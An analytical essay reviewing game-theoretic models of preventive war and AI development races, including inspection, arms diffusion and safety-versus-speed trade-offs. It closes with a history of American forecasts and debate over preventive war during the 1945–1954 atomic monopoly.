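The attacker sometimes attacks despite a "no bomb" signal because it knows how much the other side wants a bomb. Before the signal arrives, it believes that a state refusing inspection has an 82% chance of having one. Because the signal is wrong one time in five, a "no bomb" result lowers this only to 53%, where attacking and holding back are equally good for the attacker. Attacking some of the time also makes building less attractive. If the attacker always trusted a "no bomb" signal, the refusing state would certainly build.

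If the signal were right 95% of the time, the same state would build a bomb only about 6% of the time, since it would expect the attacker to find out. The attacker would never attack after a "no bomb" signal and would sometimes hold back even after a "bomb" signal. Bombs would be so rare that almost half of the "bomb" signals would be false. The chance of an attack would fall from 73% to about 9%. With these payoffs, the attacker changes from aggressive to cautious when the signal's accuracy passes about 86%.

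Jelnov and colleagues find this aggression only where the builder wants a bomb badly enough to run a considerable risk. If the builder is fairly content without one, the attacker is cautious, however poor its intelligence. They also find that more accurate intelligence benefits the builder as well as the attacker, because the builder faces fewer attacks. The builder might even gain by leaking information to the state spying on it, and a leak can be less burdensome than an inspection. When the attacker's intelligence is very good, even a builder that could easily bear inspection stops inviting it.

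### A leader that already has the weapon

An AI leader fears losing an advantage that it already holds. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, model this position more directly. One state already has a new military technology, and everyone knows that the other is trying to get it. What the leader does not know is when the rival will succeed. In each period there is some chance that it does. The leader attacks if

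chance of success × (loss of power − cost of war) × weight on the future > 1 − value of war now

The left side is what the leader expects to save by attacking before the rival succeeds. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now instead of taking everything the rival can concede and waiting. If the cost of war exceeds the loss of power, the leader never attacks.

Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.9 while it alone had the technology, but only 0.5 once the rival had it too. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 of the stake in every later year, and the leader values each year at 90% of the one before. It should attack only if the rival's chance of acquiring the technology is above about 11% a year. A leader that put the chance at 5% would wait, even though it would lose a great deal if the rival succeeded.

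In practice, a programme's chance of success usually rises as it advances. Bas and Coe show that the leader then prefers to delay war until the rival is close to succeeding. If the leader can observe the rival's progress perfectly, it waits until the last moment and attacks. If it cannot observe that progress at all, it has to spread its estimate of when the rival will succeed over many possible dates, and success may never seem imminent enough to justify a war.

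The effect can be large. Suppose the rival in this example is certain to succeed within 20 years and is equally likely to do so in any year. A leader who knew the date would always attack just before it, but one who did not would wait until the thirteenth year, when the rival's chance of succeeding that year, if it has not already, first exceeds 11%. By then there is a 60% chance that the rival has already succeeded, so uncertainty about timing cuts the chance of an attack from 100% to 40%.

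That restraint depends on a long lead. With the same payoffs and time measured in months, the leader should attack if the rival's chance of success is above about 0.9% a month. If the rival will catch up at some unknown point in the next year, the chance in the first month is 8%, so the leader should attack immediately. If it knew the date was six months away, it would wait. In this model, a lead of around six months, such as Jake Sullivan's estimate for the United States, is short enough that uncertainty about when the rival will catch up makes the leader attack sooner.

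Bas and Coe also consider the period before either side has the technology, which is the current situation with AGI. If both sides expect the leader to get the technology first, the rival may attack because it expects to lose by this, while the leader has no reason to attack. Suppose the leader has a 30% chance of getting the technology in the next period and the rival has a 10% chance, and that having it alone would raise either side's probability of victory from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected shift is then 0.08 in the leader's favour. If both had a 20% chance, the expected shift would be zero and neither side would attack. Bas and Coe also argue that war at this stage becomes less likely when states cannot forecast what the next technology will do. Doubt about who is ahead therefore makes an attack less likely before anyone has the technology, provided both sides share that doubt.

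A later model, in Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), lets the rival choose whether to invest in a weapon while the other state observes its progress imperfectly. Without a deal to stop the programme, the observer again watches and attacks only when success seems imminent. Much then depends on luck, because the rival may make a breakthrough before the observer notices, or the observer may attack because it wrongly believes the weapon is nearly finished. In this model, the observer gives way once the rival has nuclear weapons, and no war occurs.

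### Where the models disagree

Debs and Monteiro and Jelnov and colleagues both find that better intelligence makes an attack less likely. Bas and Coe's 2012 model suggests the opposite, because a leader that can see exactly how far its rival has got will know when to strike. The results differ because the models of hidden arming and inspection let a rival give up its programme when it knows it is closely watched. In the 2012 model the rival never stops trying, so better intelligence only improves the attacker's timing. When Bas and Coe let the rival choose, in 2016, they still found that better monitoring may encourage proliferation.

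The two models differ, for the same reason, on whether a rival benefits from being watched. In Jelnov and colleagues' model the builder gains from being easy to observe, while in Bas and Coe's the rival should conceal its progress, because a leader that is never sure the rival is close to success may miss its chance to act.

The models also differ in whether the weapon deters the attacker. In a model by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, which Jelnov and colleagues compare with their own, an opportunistic strong state wants to attack only if the weak state does not have the weapon. Ambiguity protects the weak state because the attacker might face retaliation. In the inspection model, the attacker wants to strike because the weapon may be there. An AI leader might respond in either way to a rival's secret system, depending on whether the leader thought the system could already retaliate.

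The modellers also disagree about how easily a deal could solve the commitment problem. Fearon suggests that a rising state might avoid an attack by handing over or limiting the sources of its new strength, much as great powers once compensated one another when one of them gained territory. Bas and Coe doubt that this works for a technology that matters enough to fight over, because the transfers would have to be so large that they would soon threaten the existence of the state making them. In a separate paper on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when success seems near. The late deal is more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its programme.

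### Applying the models to an AI leader

Most of these models concern a stronger state that suspects a weaker one of arming. An AI leader already knows that its rival is developing AI, but is unsure of the size of its own lead and whether it could win. Its rival also has nuclear weapons.

The closest AI equivalent of hidden arming would be a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. Debs and Monteiro's result applies fairly well to this case. A rival that had no such programme might be unable to prove it, and the leader might attack even after finding no evidence of one. Inspection could also be unusually risky for an AI developer, since opening its data centres and code might reveal the technology being inspected. Many governments might therefore resemble the state that always refuses inspection.

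The assumption that the attack works is a bigger problem. Suppose that in Jelnov and colleagues' example an attack destroys the bomb only half the time. Building is then worth at least 0.5 to the rival, compared with at most 0.15 for holding back, so the rival always builds, and the quality of the leader's intelligence about whether it is building no longer matters. The leader's choice depends instead on its odds of success and the consequences of failure. If failure only leaves the bomb in place, the leader always attacks. If failure also brings retaliation that lowers its payoff by more than 0.7, it never does. The threat of attack can deter this rival only if attacks succeed at least 85% of the time. An AI leader that cannot count on success therefore faces the threshold calculation again, and the finding that poor intelligence leads to aggression does not apply to it.

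Powell's condition carries over, and it makes war against a nuclear power hard to justify. If war would destroy half of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning would have to rise by more than 1, which is impossible. A leader that expected nuclear retaliation to destroy that much should therefore hold back however fast the rival was rising. It might attack if it thought its AI could disarm the rival. Suppose war would destroy 10% of the stake if its lead were large enough to do so, and 90% if it were not. If the rival's chance of winning were about to rise by 0.5, the leader should attack only if it were at least 71% sure that its lead was large enough. Even with the largest possible rise, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Doubt about the size of its lead restrains such a leader because it raises the expected destruction. But a leader that feared its rival's rule more than nuclear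 war would count the destruction as a smaller share of the stake, and might attack when less sure of its lead.

Fearon's account of private information fits AI better than it fits many older weapons. The leader knows its own unreleased models and the rival knows its own, so neither has all the information needed to measure the lead. Both also have reasons to mislead. A rival that is behind might exaggerate its progress to look too strong to attack, or play it down so that the leader feels no urgency. A wary government would therefore discount Moonshot's claim to have matched the best American models, even if the claim was sincere. A leader that discounts everything it hears may well think its advantage is larger than the rival thinks it is, and the two may fail to find a deal that both would accept.

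These models are most worrying when applied to sabotage. If the two sides' combined losses from an attack fall from 0.2 to 0.02 in Debs and Monteiro's example with a 50% chance of detection, the target arms only about 10% of the time, because the attacker needs so little suspicion to act. But the attacker strikes after half of all reports that show no arming, and 86% of its attacks fall on a target that was not arming. Sabotage of AI projects with similarly small losses might follow the same pattern if the rival could credibly be deterred from a crash programme. If the rival would press on regardless, the leader would be less likely to attack a project that was not a crash programme, but its attacks would also do less to change the rival's behaviour.

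## AI race models: how knowledge of the rival's position affects haste

A leader that fears a rival will catch up can also respond by working faster. Most formal models of AI races are about this response. They show how much safety each side will give up to finish first. Only a few of these models let one side sabotage or strike the other.

### A race that the best team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model on which most later work builds. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's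 payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* equals 1, losing to a team whose AI works is as bad as a disaster.

With two teams, the winner's safety depends on what the teams know:

| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | μ / 2*e* |
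| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* / (1 + *e*) |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / *e* |

The rule for shared knowledge follows from the weaker team's choice. To win, it would have to take fewer precautions than the leader by more than Δ, the size of the lead. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning that way is worth at most *s* − Δ to the weaker team, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. This means a leader has to be more reckless to stay in front when its lead is small than when it is large.

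Suppose μ is 2 and *e* is 1. A team with a capability of 1.8 that doesn't know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.9. If both teams learn that the rival's capability is 1.6, the leader cuts its safety level to 0.2. If they learn that it is 0.5, the leader takes complete precautions. Uncertainty about its lead therefore makes this leader more cautious when the rival is close, but slightly less cautious when the rival is far behind.

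Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is:

| Enmity | μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always the safest condition. Shared knowledge is usually the most dangerous when enmity is high, but it can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and μ are both low. With private knowledge, only weak teams take large risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if every team is weak. With shared knowledge, a reckless winner is likely if the two best teams are close. As μ grows, it becomes rare for every team to be weak much faster than it becomes rare for the two best teams to be close.

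Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. A leader today can test its own models, so the comparison between private and shared knowledge is more relevant.

### When luck matters too

In that model, even a tiny advantage guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same trade-off between safety and performance but gave the weaker side some chance of winning. Two states race, and a state's performance is again its capability minus its safety. Its chance of winning is

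1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × its lead in performance))

The parameter *m* measures how decisive the race is. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 52% when *m* is 1, to 65% when *m* is 6, and to 88% when *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the case in which *m* is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared the same three conditions: neither state knows either side's capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. They proved that the race is always at least as safe when states know neither capability as when each knows only its own. States that don't know whether they are strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help them, so they are reluctant to do it.

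Making capabilities public has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart compete less, and states that learn they are close sacrifice safety to get ahead. Solving the model's equations for an enmity of 0.9 shows how large each effect can be:

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of disaster if both know they are level | Chance of disaster if both know the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 9% |
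| 6 | 63% | 10% |
| 20 | 89% | 4% |

When the gap is 1, the leader takes complete precautions, and the remaining danger comes from a careless follower that occasionally gets lucky.

Which effect dominates depends on how decisive the race is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where enmity is 0.9 and capabilities range up to 1.44, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge if *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. As luck becomes more important, states that know they are level gain less from cutting corners and quickly become more careful. Under private knowledge, weak states change more slowly because they suspect they are behind, so they keep taking risks even against an equally weak rival.

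Extra effort probably becomes more decisive as a race goes on. At the beginning nobody knows which approach will work, so extra effort may achieve nothing. Near the end the remaining steps are clearer, and a little more speed is more likely to determine who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a race and secrecy is better late. If so, good intelligence about a rival's AI would become more dangerous as AGI approached, when a leader would most want it.

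They illustrate the two effects with historical cases. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated Soviet progress in space, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority. Sputnik's launch showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and Eisenhower reversed that decision. South Africa, by contrast, had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. But doubt did not slow the first nuclear race. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. These cases are consistent with the model but do not test it, because the authors selected them and some show only greater effort, with no clear loss of safety.

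The model also leaves out some choices that an AI leader would have, such as spying, revealing its progress selectively or attacking. In the basic version, the loser cannot cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, the race became more dangerous whatever the states knew.

### Followers that gamble

An earlier paper, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), models the race over time. Each side's knowledge grows randomly, so a follower may catch up. In every period, each side can wait to understand the technology better, deploy a safer but weaker version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Both always know how far apart they are, so any haste in the model comes from the gap rather than from uncertainty about it.

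A close race can be safer or more dangerous than an unequal one. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it may deploy an unsafe system because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls when it draws level. Stafford and colleagues compare this follower to a runner too far back to win fairly but near enough to win by cheating. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is very far behind, it does not take this gamble, and the danger rises if it catches up.

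A leader that is sure of its lead might still deploy early, to win before a follower that is set on not losing does something reckless. Learning the size of the gap would therefore calm the leader only if the gap was too large for the follower to close by gambling, or if the follower did not much mind losing.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which human players chose between safe and unsafe development. Once one player had acted unsafely, the other became more likely to do the same, and players' positions in the race also affected their choices. The pattern did not require players who generally liked risk. However, it comes from exploratory analyses of a simple game, and the players were not governments.

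### Why uncertainty may not slow a race

Competitors can benefit from waiting to learn more, even in a race. Companies competing for a patent may all hold back if the technology is uncertain enough, much as marathon runners pace one another before a final sprint. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, tries to explain why the United States and China are speeding up AI development instead.

In this model two states decide when to deploy AGI. Its chance of being safe rises the longer they wait, and a disaster would harm both equally, whichever of them caused it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

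- deploying first: (chance of safety × prize) − (chance of disaster × damage) − cost of deployment
- coming second: −(chance of disaster × damage)

Suppose the prize is worth 100, a disaster would do damage of 500, AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and deploying it costs 10. Deploying first is then worth −30 and coming second −100, so each state would rather go first even though it expects a loss. The expected damage is the same in both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. With the other values fixed, a state would deploy for any prize above 12.5, but its expected payoff from deploying is positive only if the prize is above 137.5. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region".

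A nuclear first strike is different because a state that holds back avoids the damage. With the same numbers, a strike would be worth making only if the prize exceeded 137.5. As in the threshold calculation, a large loss from failure discourages open attack. Fear of catastrophe can therefore prevent an attack even when it doesn't prevent haste.

Both states in Tan's model know all the payoffs. The uncertainty is about how the value of AGI will change, and this uncertainty does not appear in either threshold. This is a reason why doubt about the technology may not slow a race, but the model does not cover doubt about the rival's progress.

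Tan discusses that doubt separately, without deriving the conclusions mathematically. A leader that doesn't know how close its rival is will feel pressure to deploy early. If reliable monitoring showed that the rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could take the time to make its AI safe. If monitoring showed that the two were close, the one behind might release an unsafe system in self-defence.

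The argument about a distant rival seems sound. Tan's comparison of going first with coming second assumes that somebody is about to deploy. A leader that is confident of a long lead can do better by waiting and still going first. Doubt about its lead makes the leader less sure that it can do this, and so more likely to rush.

### Pausing with a known lead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. They suggest that when uncertainty about the technology (σ) is low, a confident front-runner may race, while higher uncertainty makes both sides hesitate because neither can be sure of winning.

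Both states know the gap between them exactly. The parameter σ measures how much luck affects the result. It is the inverse of decisiveness, *m*, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

The equations also give a less simple picture of the leader. The table shows how bad a catastrophe would have to be for the leader to pause while its rival raced, if the winner took everything. A value of 1 means the catastrophe would be as bad as a safe victory is good. Racing gives the rival a boost equal to a lead of 0.15.

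| Leader's known lead | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.9 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | Always pauses | 0.15 |

More uncertainty makes the leader more willing to pause when its lead is short, as Roussel and colleagues say, but less willing when its lead is 0.3. With that larger lead, a leader that can count on its advantage will probably win even if it pauses, so it doesn't need to risk racing. If luck matters more, it may need to race to protect its position.

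Roussel and colleagues conjecture that doubt about the gap itself would also favour a pause. They cite Armstrong and colleagues in support but did not model the effect. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that the conjecture would hold when a small lead is decisive but could fail otherwise.

### Acceleration and sabotage

Two models from RAND leave the size of the lead out of the analysis. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, gave two countries a choice between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with a lower probability, *x*. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost *c* from catastrophic risks. Both will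 accelerate, whatever they expect of each other, if

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, both countries accelerate whenever *c* is below 16. Each would be better off if both kept to the baseline, but neither can gain by slowing down alone. If *c* is above 16, it is stable for both to accelerate or for both to keep to the baseline, because each country wants to do what it expects the other to do.

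The countries start level and know all these values, so this model has no leader that could be unsure of its lead. Abraham and colleagues left incomplete information to future work. Better information could still help. Restraint would be possible if the countries agreed that the risks were high, and being able to check the rival's pace would make its restraint easier to trust. In a version with many rounds, the countries can also keep each other to the baseline by threatening to accelerate if the other cheats, but only if they can detect cheating.

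*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses companies that see a rival's new capabilities only after the rival deploys them. The longer deployment takes, the larger the lead a company can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break a mutual slowdown. In this model, poor knowledge of a rival's position encourages haste even when both companies would prefer to slow down.

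*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) added hostile action. In its single-round game, the United States and China sabotage each other, although they would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating. Root then added repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" produced by AGI breakthroughs. Each addition made the competition less stable. Cooperation became more plausible only when Root added growing risks to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control.

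In a prisoner's dilemma like Root's, each side does better by sabotaging its rival whatever the rival does, so sabotage does not depend on uncertainty about who is ahead. Better intelligence would change a country's choice only if it changed what the country expected to gain or lose. Root's model is bleaker than Debs and Monteiro's bargaining model, where a target stops arming if its opponent can watch it closely enough.

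### Assumptions behind the opposite results

Much of the disagreement comes from modellers' different assumptions about how decisive a small lead would be. A leader that believes in the dominance doctrine would expect even a narrow lead to be decisive, so it would be alarmed to learn that its rival was close. A leader that believes in the replacement doctrine has less reason to cut corners over a gap of a few months. The same intelligence estimate could therefore lead one government to rush but not another.

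The results also depend on whether safety work slows development. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every precaution lowers a team's score. If capability matters far more than precautions, a team gains little by skipping them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, raising μ, the importance of capability relative to precautions, from 2 to 10 lowers the chance of disaster under shared knowledge from 42% to 10%. Abraham and colleagues also note that hurried development might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slowed the country down. If safety work did not slow development, knowing the rival's position would give a leader no reason to neglect it, though it might still affect a decision to attack.

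Finally, most of these models assume that both sides learn the same thing, whereas intelligence on a rival is usually one-sided. In the earlier example of Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9 when neither knows the other's capability and 0.2 when both do. If only the stronger team finds out, and the weaker one suspects nothing, the weaker team still chooses a safety level of 0.8 and scores 0.8. The stronger team can then take almost complete precautions and still win. If only the weaker team finds out, it cuts its safety level to just under 0.7 and wins instead. This leader is therefore more careful when it alone knows that its rival is close, but much less careful when both know, because the rival reacts.

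A rival may also infer a leader's progress from what the leader discloses. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that can publish proof of a dangerous capability so that others can defend against it, but the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. In one numerical example, a rival that would otherwise keep its planned pace speeds up after 61% of warnings, even though each warning proves that the danger is real. More advanced laboratories lose more when a rival speeds up, so they warn less often. Adding a confidential channel to those who can fix the problem cuts the rival's chance of speeding up after a public warning to about 8%.

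Ding cites a recent case in which news of progress seems to have had this effect. OpenAI reported that it began focused work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In Ding's model, a rival reacts this way only if it thinks it can still catch up, and the same news would discourage it if the lead looked insurmountable.

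## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1954

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build them eventually but did not know when, and they never attacked to prevent it. This is the closest historical case to the position of an AI leader, and officials left a written record of what they believed about their lead. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union for years after losing its monopoly, so the debate over preventive war continued until about 1954.

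### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project and was the only person with access to all of its secrets. Yet in three months he gave three different forecasts of how long another country would need to build an atomic bomb, as Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In September 1945 he told the War Department that the Soviets might need about ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would take 5 to 20 years, depending on how hard it tried. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. According to an article in War on the Rocks, President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" match the American achievement.

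Formal intelligence estimates came from the Office of Reports and Estimates (ORE), which belonged to the CIA and, before 1947, to its predecessor. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces how they changed:

| Date of estimate | Forecast of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Doubtful before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 |
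| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to Truman from the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, had given mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The test came about ten months before that and almost four years before the date the memorandum gave as most probable.

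The analysts admitted that they were unsure. In 1946 they called their projections "at best educated guesswork", and Hillenkoetter told Truman that it was impossible to determine the project's exact status. But they were too confident in the dates they forecast. Steury finds that their forecasts became more precise but less accurate as they refined them. The NATO officials in the earlier survey were overconfident in the same way.

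Some people with less information made better forecasts. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviets might need six years to build a bomb, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that they would need about five. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to expect the Soviets to take longer. Unlike most commentators, Groves knew that a trust under his control had secured 97% of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles, which did slow the Soviets, but that he did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force a ruined economy to overcome them.

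The forecasts were also vaguer than they looked. "Five years" could refer to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Military services tended to favour dates that suited them. The Air Force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet weapon early, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected one later. Gordin thinks the Soviet bomb was easy to forecast compared with AGI, because the Americans had only one adversary to watch and already knew how to build the weapon.

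### What the analysts could see

American intelligence had no agents in the Soviet Union, and Soviet scientists had stopped discussing atomic research openly when the Second World War began. ORE's analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, therefore relied on things they thought they could measure, chiefly the supply of uranium. Prewar geological surveys showed little high-grade ore in the Soviet Union, and the analysts concluded that the shortage would hold back the whole programme. They did not know that the Soviets were already mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals.

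Other evidence should have made them doubt the surveys. From December 1946, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium, which can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. The plant was soon shipping 30 tons a month to the Soviet Union, enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The entire United States made 3 to 5 tons of such calcium a year. ORE's analysts recognised that the shipments pointed to two large plutonium reactors. But they reasoned that the Soviets did not have enough uranium to supply such a project, and kept their forecast.

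Better intelligence did not correct the error in time. In a State Department cover note to the July 1949 estimate, R. Gordon Arneson wrote that reliable evidence now supported what had previously been educated guesses. Analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to produce heavy water, which can be used to run a plutonium reactor. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had picked up even a poor-quality rumour that the Soviets were making or buying reactor-grade graphite, the main alternative, though Arneson did not rule it out. The reactor that made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb did use graphite.

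The analysts also based their timetable for a Soviet bomb on the American project. This left out the help the Soviets got from German scientists, spies and published American reports, and the advantage of knowing that a bomb could be built. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified records on the Soviet test, estimates that espionage alone saved the Soviets a year or two.

Confidence in a long monopoly may have made the intelligence worse. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. Houghton (2013) argues in *The Principal Uncertainty* that American leaders let a capable wartime atomic intelligence service lapse because they assumed they had years, perhaps decades, to rebuild it. The poor estimates that followed gave them no reason to hurry.

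The United States was much better at detecting the Soviet test than at predicting it. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris. Six days later Hillenkoetter gave Truman a report whose first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia, according to Burr (2019). Truman announced the test on 23 September. Yet ORE was so cut off from this work that three days before the announcement it issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date.

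American leaders could therefore learn within weeks that their monopoly had ended, but they could not tell beforehand that it was about to end. A leader in that position can miss its chance to strike, as in Bas and Coe's 2012 model.

Soviet leaders tried to exploit this uncertainty. In November 1947 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, hinted that the bomb had "long ceased to be a secret". When the Soviets did test a bomb, they kept quiet about it. Gordin attributes both choices to fear of an American attack. The hint might deter one, and silence might avoid provoking one before the Soviets had built up a stockpile.

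### What the American bombs could do

American planners also doubted how much their monopoly was worth in a war. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives these totals:

| Year | Weapons | Total explosive power (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
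| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.80 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 339.01 |

The early stockpile figures are uncertain. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives 110 weapons for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The number ready for use could also be much smaller than the official total. In April 1947 the stockpile probably contained parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. The first mass-produced bomb did not enter production until March 1949, according to Norris, Cochran and Arkin.

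American officials had no agreed figure for how many bombs would be enough. In September 1945, the Army Air Forces sent Groves a study of how many they needed, and he replied that the number seemed excessive (Groves and Norstad, *Atomic Bomb Production*, 1945).

Planners were also unsure how the bombs would win a war. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes an unresolved choice between destroying Soviet industry and breaking the population's will. The planners mostly chose industry. In 1948 they considered a massive attack on the Soviet people instead, but decided they did not understand well enough how killing civilians would affect morale.

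In 1949 a military committee studied the probable effects of atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities. A year earlier, the official count of American bombs had been below 70. The committee's *Harmon Report* (1949) estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry and could kill as many as 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. It concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate, and might even strengthen the public's will to fight. The historian Holloway notes that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, then approved a war plan that assumed such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. They still kept atomic bombing at the centre of their plans, because the committee had found no other way to do serious damage quickly.

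### Who argued for attacking

Many of the advocates of preventive war were military officers who believed that bombers would usually reach their targets, and that the only real defence was therefore to destroy the enemy's forces first. General Orvil Anderson taught this at the Air War College, and in a 1950 interview he recommended preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. In a classified memo two years earlier, Admiral Ralph Ofstie had urged a preventive war with heavy use of nuclear weapons. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in an August 1950 speech that the United States should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace".

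A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini proposed, more cautiously, that the government redefine aggression so that American forces could attack before an enemy inflicted significant damage. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the board's report, they marked these paragraphs for Truman's attention and called the matter a political decision for the president.

Gentile treats all of this as support for preventive war, but part of the board's proposal was strictly preemption, because the board was concerned with an enemy preparing an atomic attack. Support for starting a war just to stop the Soviet Union from growing stronger was probably narrower. Bernard Brodie later described preventive war as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority" of Americans.

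The idea also had supporters outside the military. In the late 1940s the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that while the West still had the advantage, it should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make the Soviets accept international control of atomic energy. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a preventive attack as soon as possible, according to a 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine. He reportedly thought war with the Soviets was inevitable.

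Few of these arguments depended on doubt about the American lead. The advocates were mostly confident that the Soviets would build a nuclear force and that it would be extremely dangerous. Anderson and Matthews made their public statements a year after the Soviet test, when everyone knew the monopoly was over. This is closer to Levy's evidence that leaders gamble when decline looks certain than to the claim that uncertainty drives them to attack.

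### Why the government refused

*NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, contains the fullest official discussion of preventive war from these years. Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, led the team that wrote it, as his biography *America's Cold Warrior* recounts. The paper lists going to war in the near future as one of four possible courses and rejects it.

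One of their reasons was military. The United States could open a war only with atomic weapons, and the drafters doubted that these would make the Soviet government surrender. They thought Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Europe and Asia, and that a long war would follow, destroying the free institutions of Western Europe that the United States wanted to protect.

They also objected on moral and political grounds. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Even more people in allied countries would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable postwar international order. The drafters thought these objections ruled out a preventive attack, but they accepted preemption. If a Soviet blow was already on its way or about to fall, they wanted American forces to strike first if possible.

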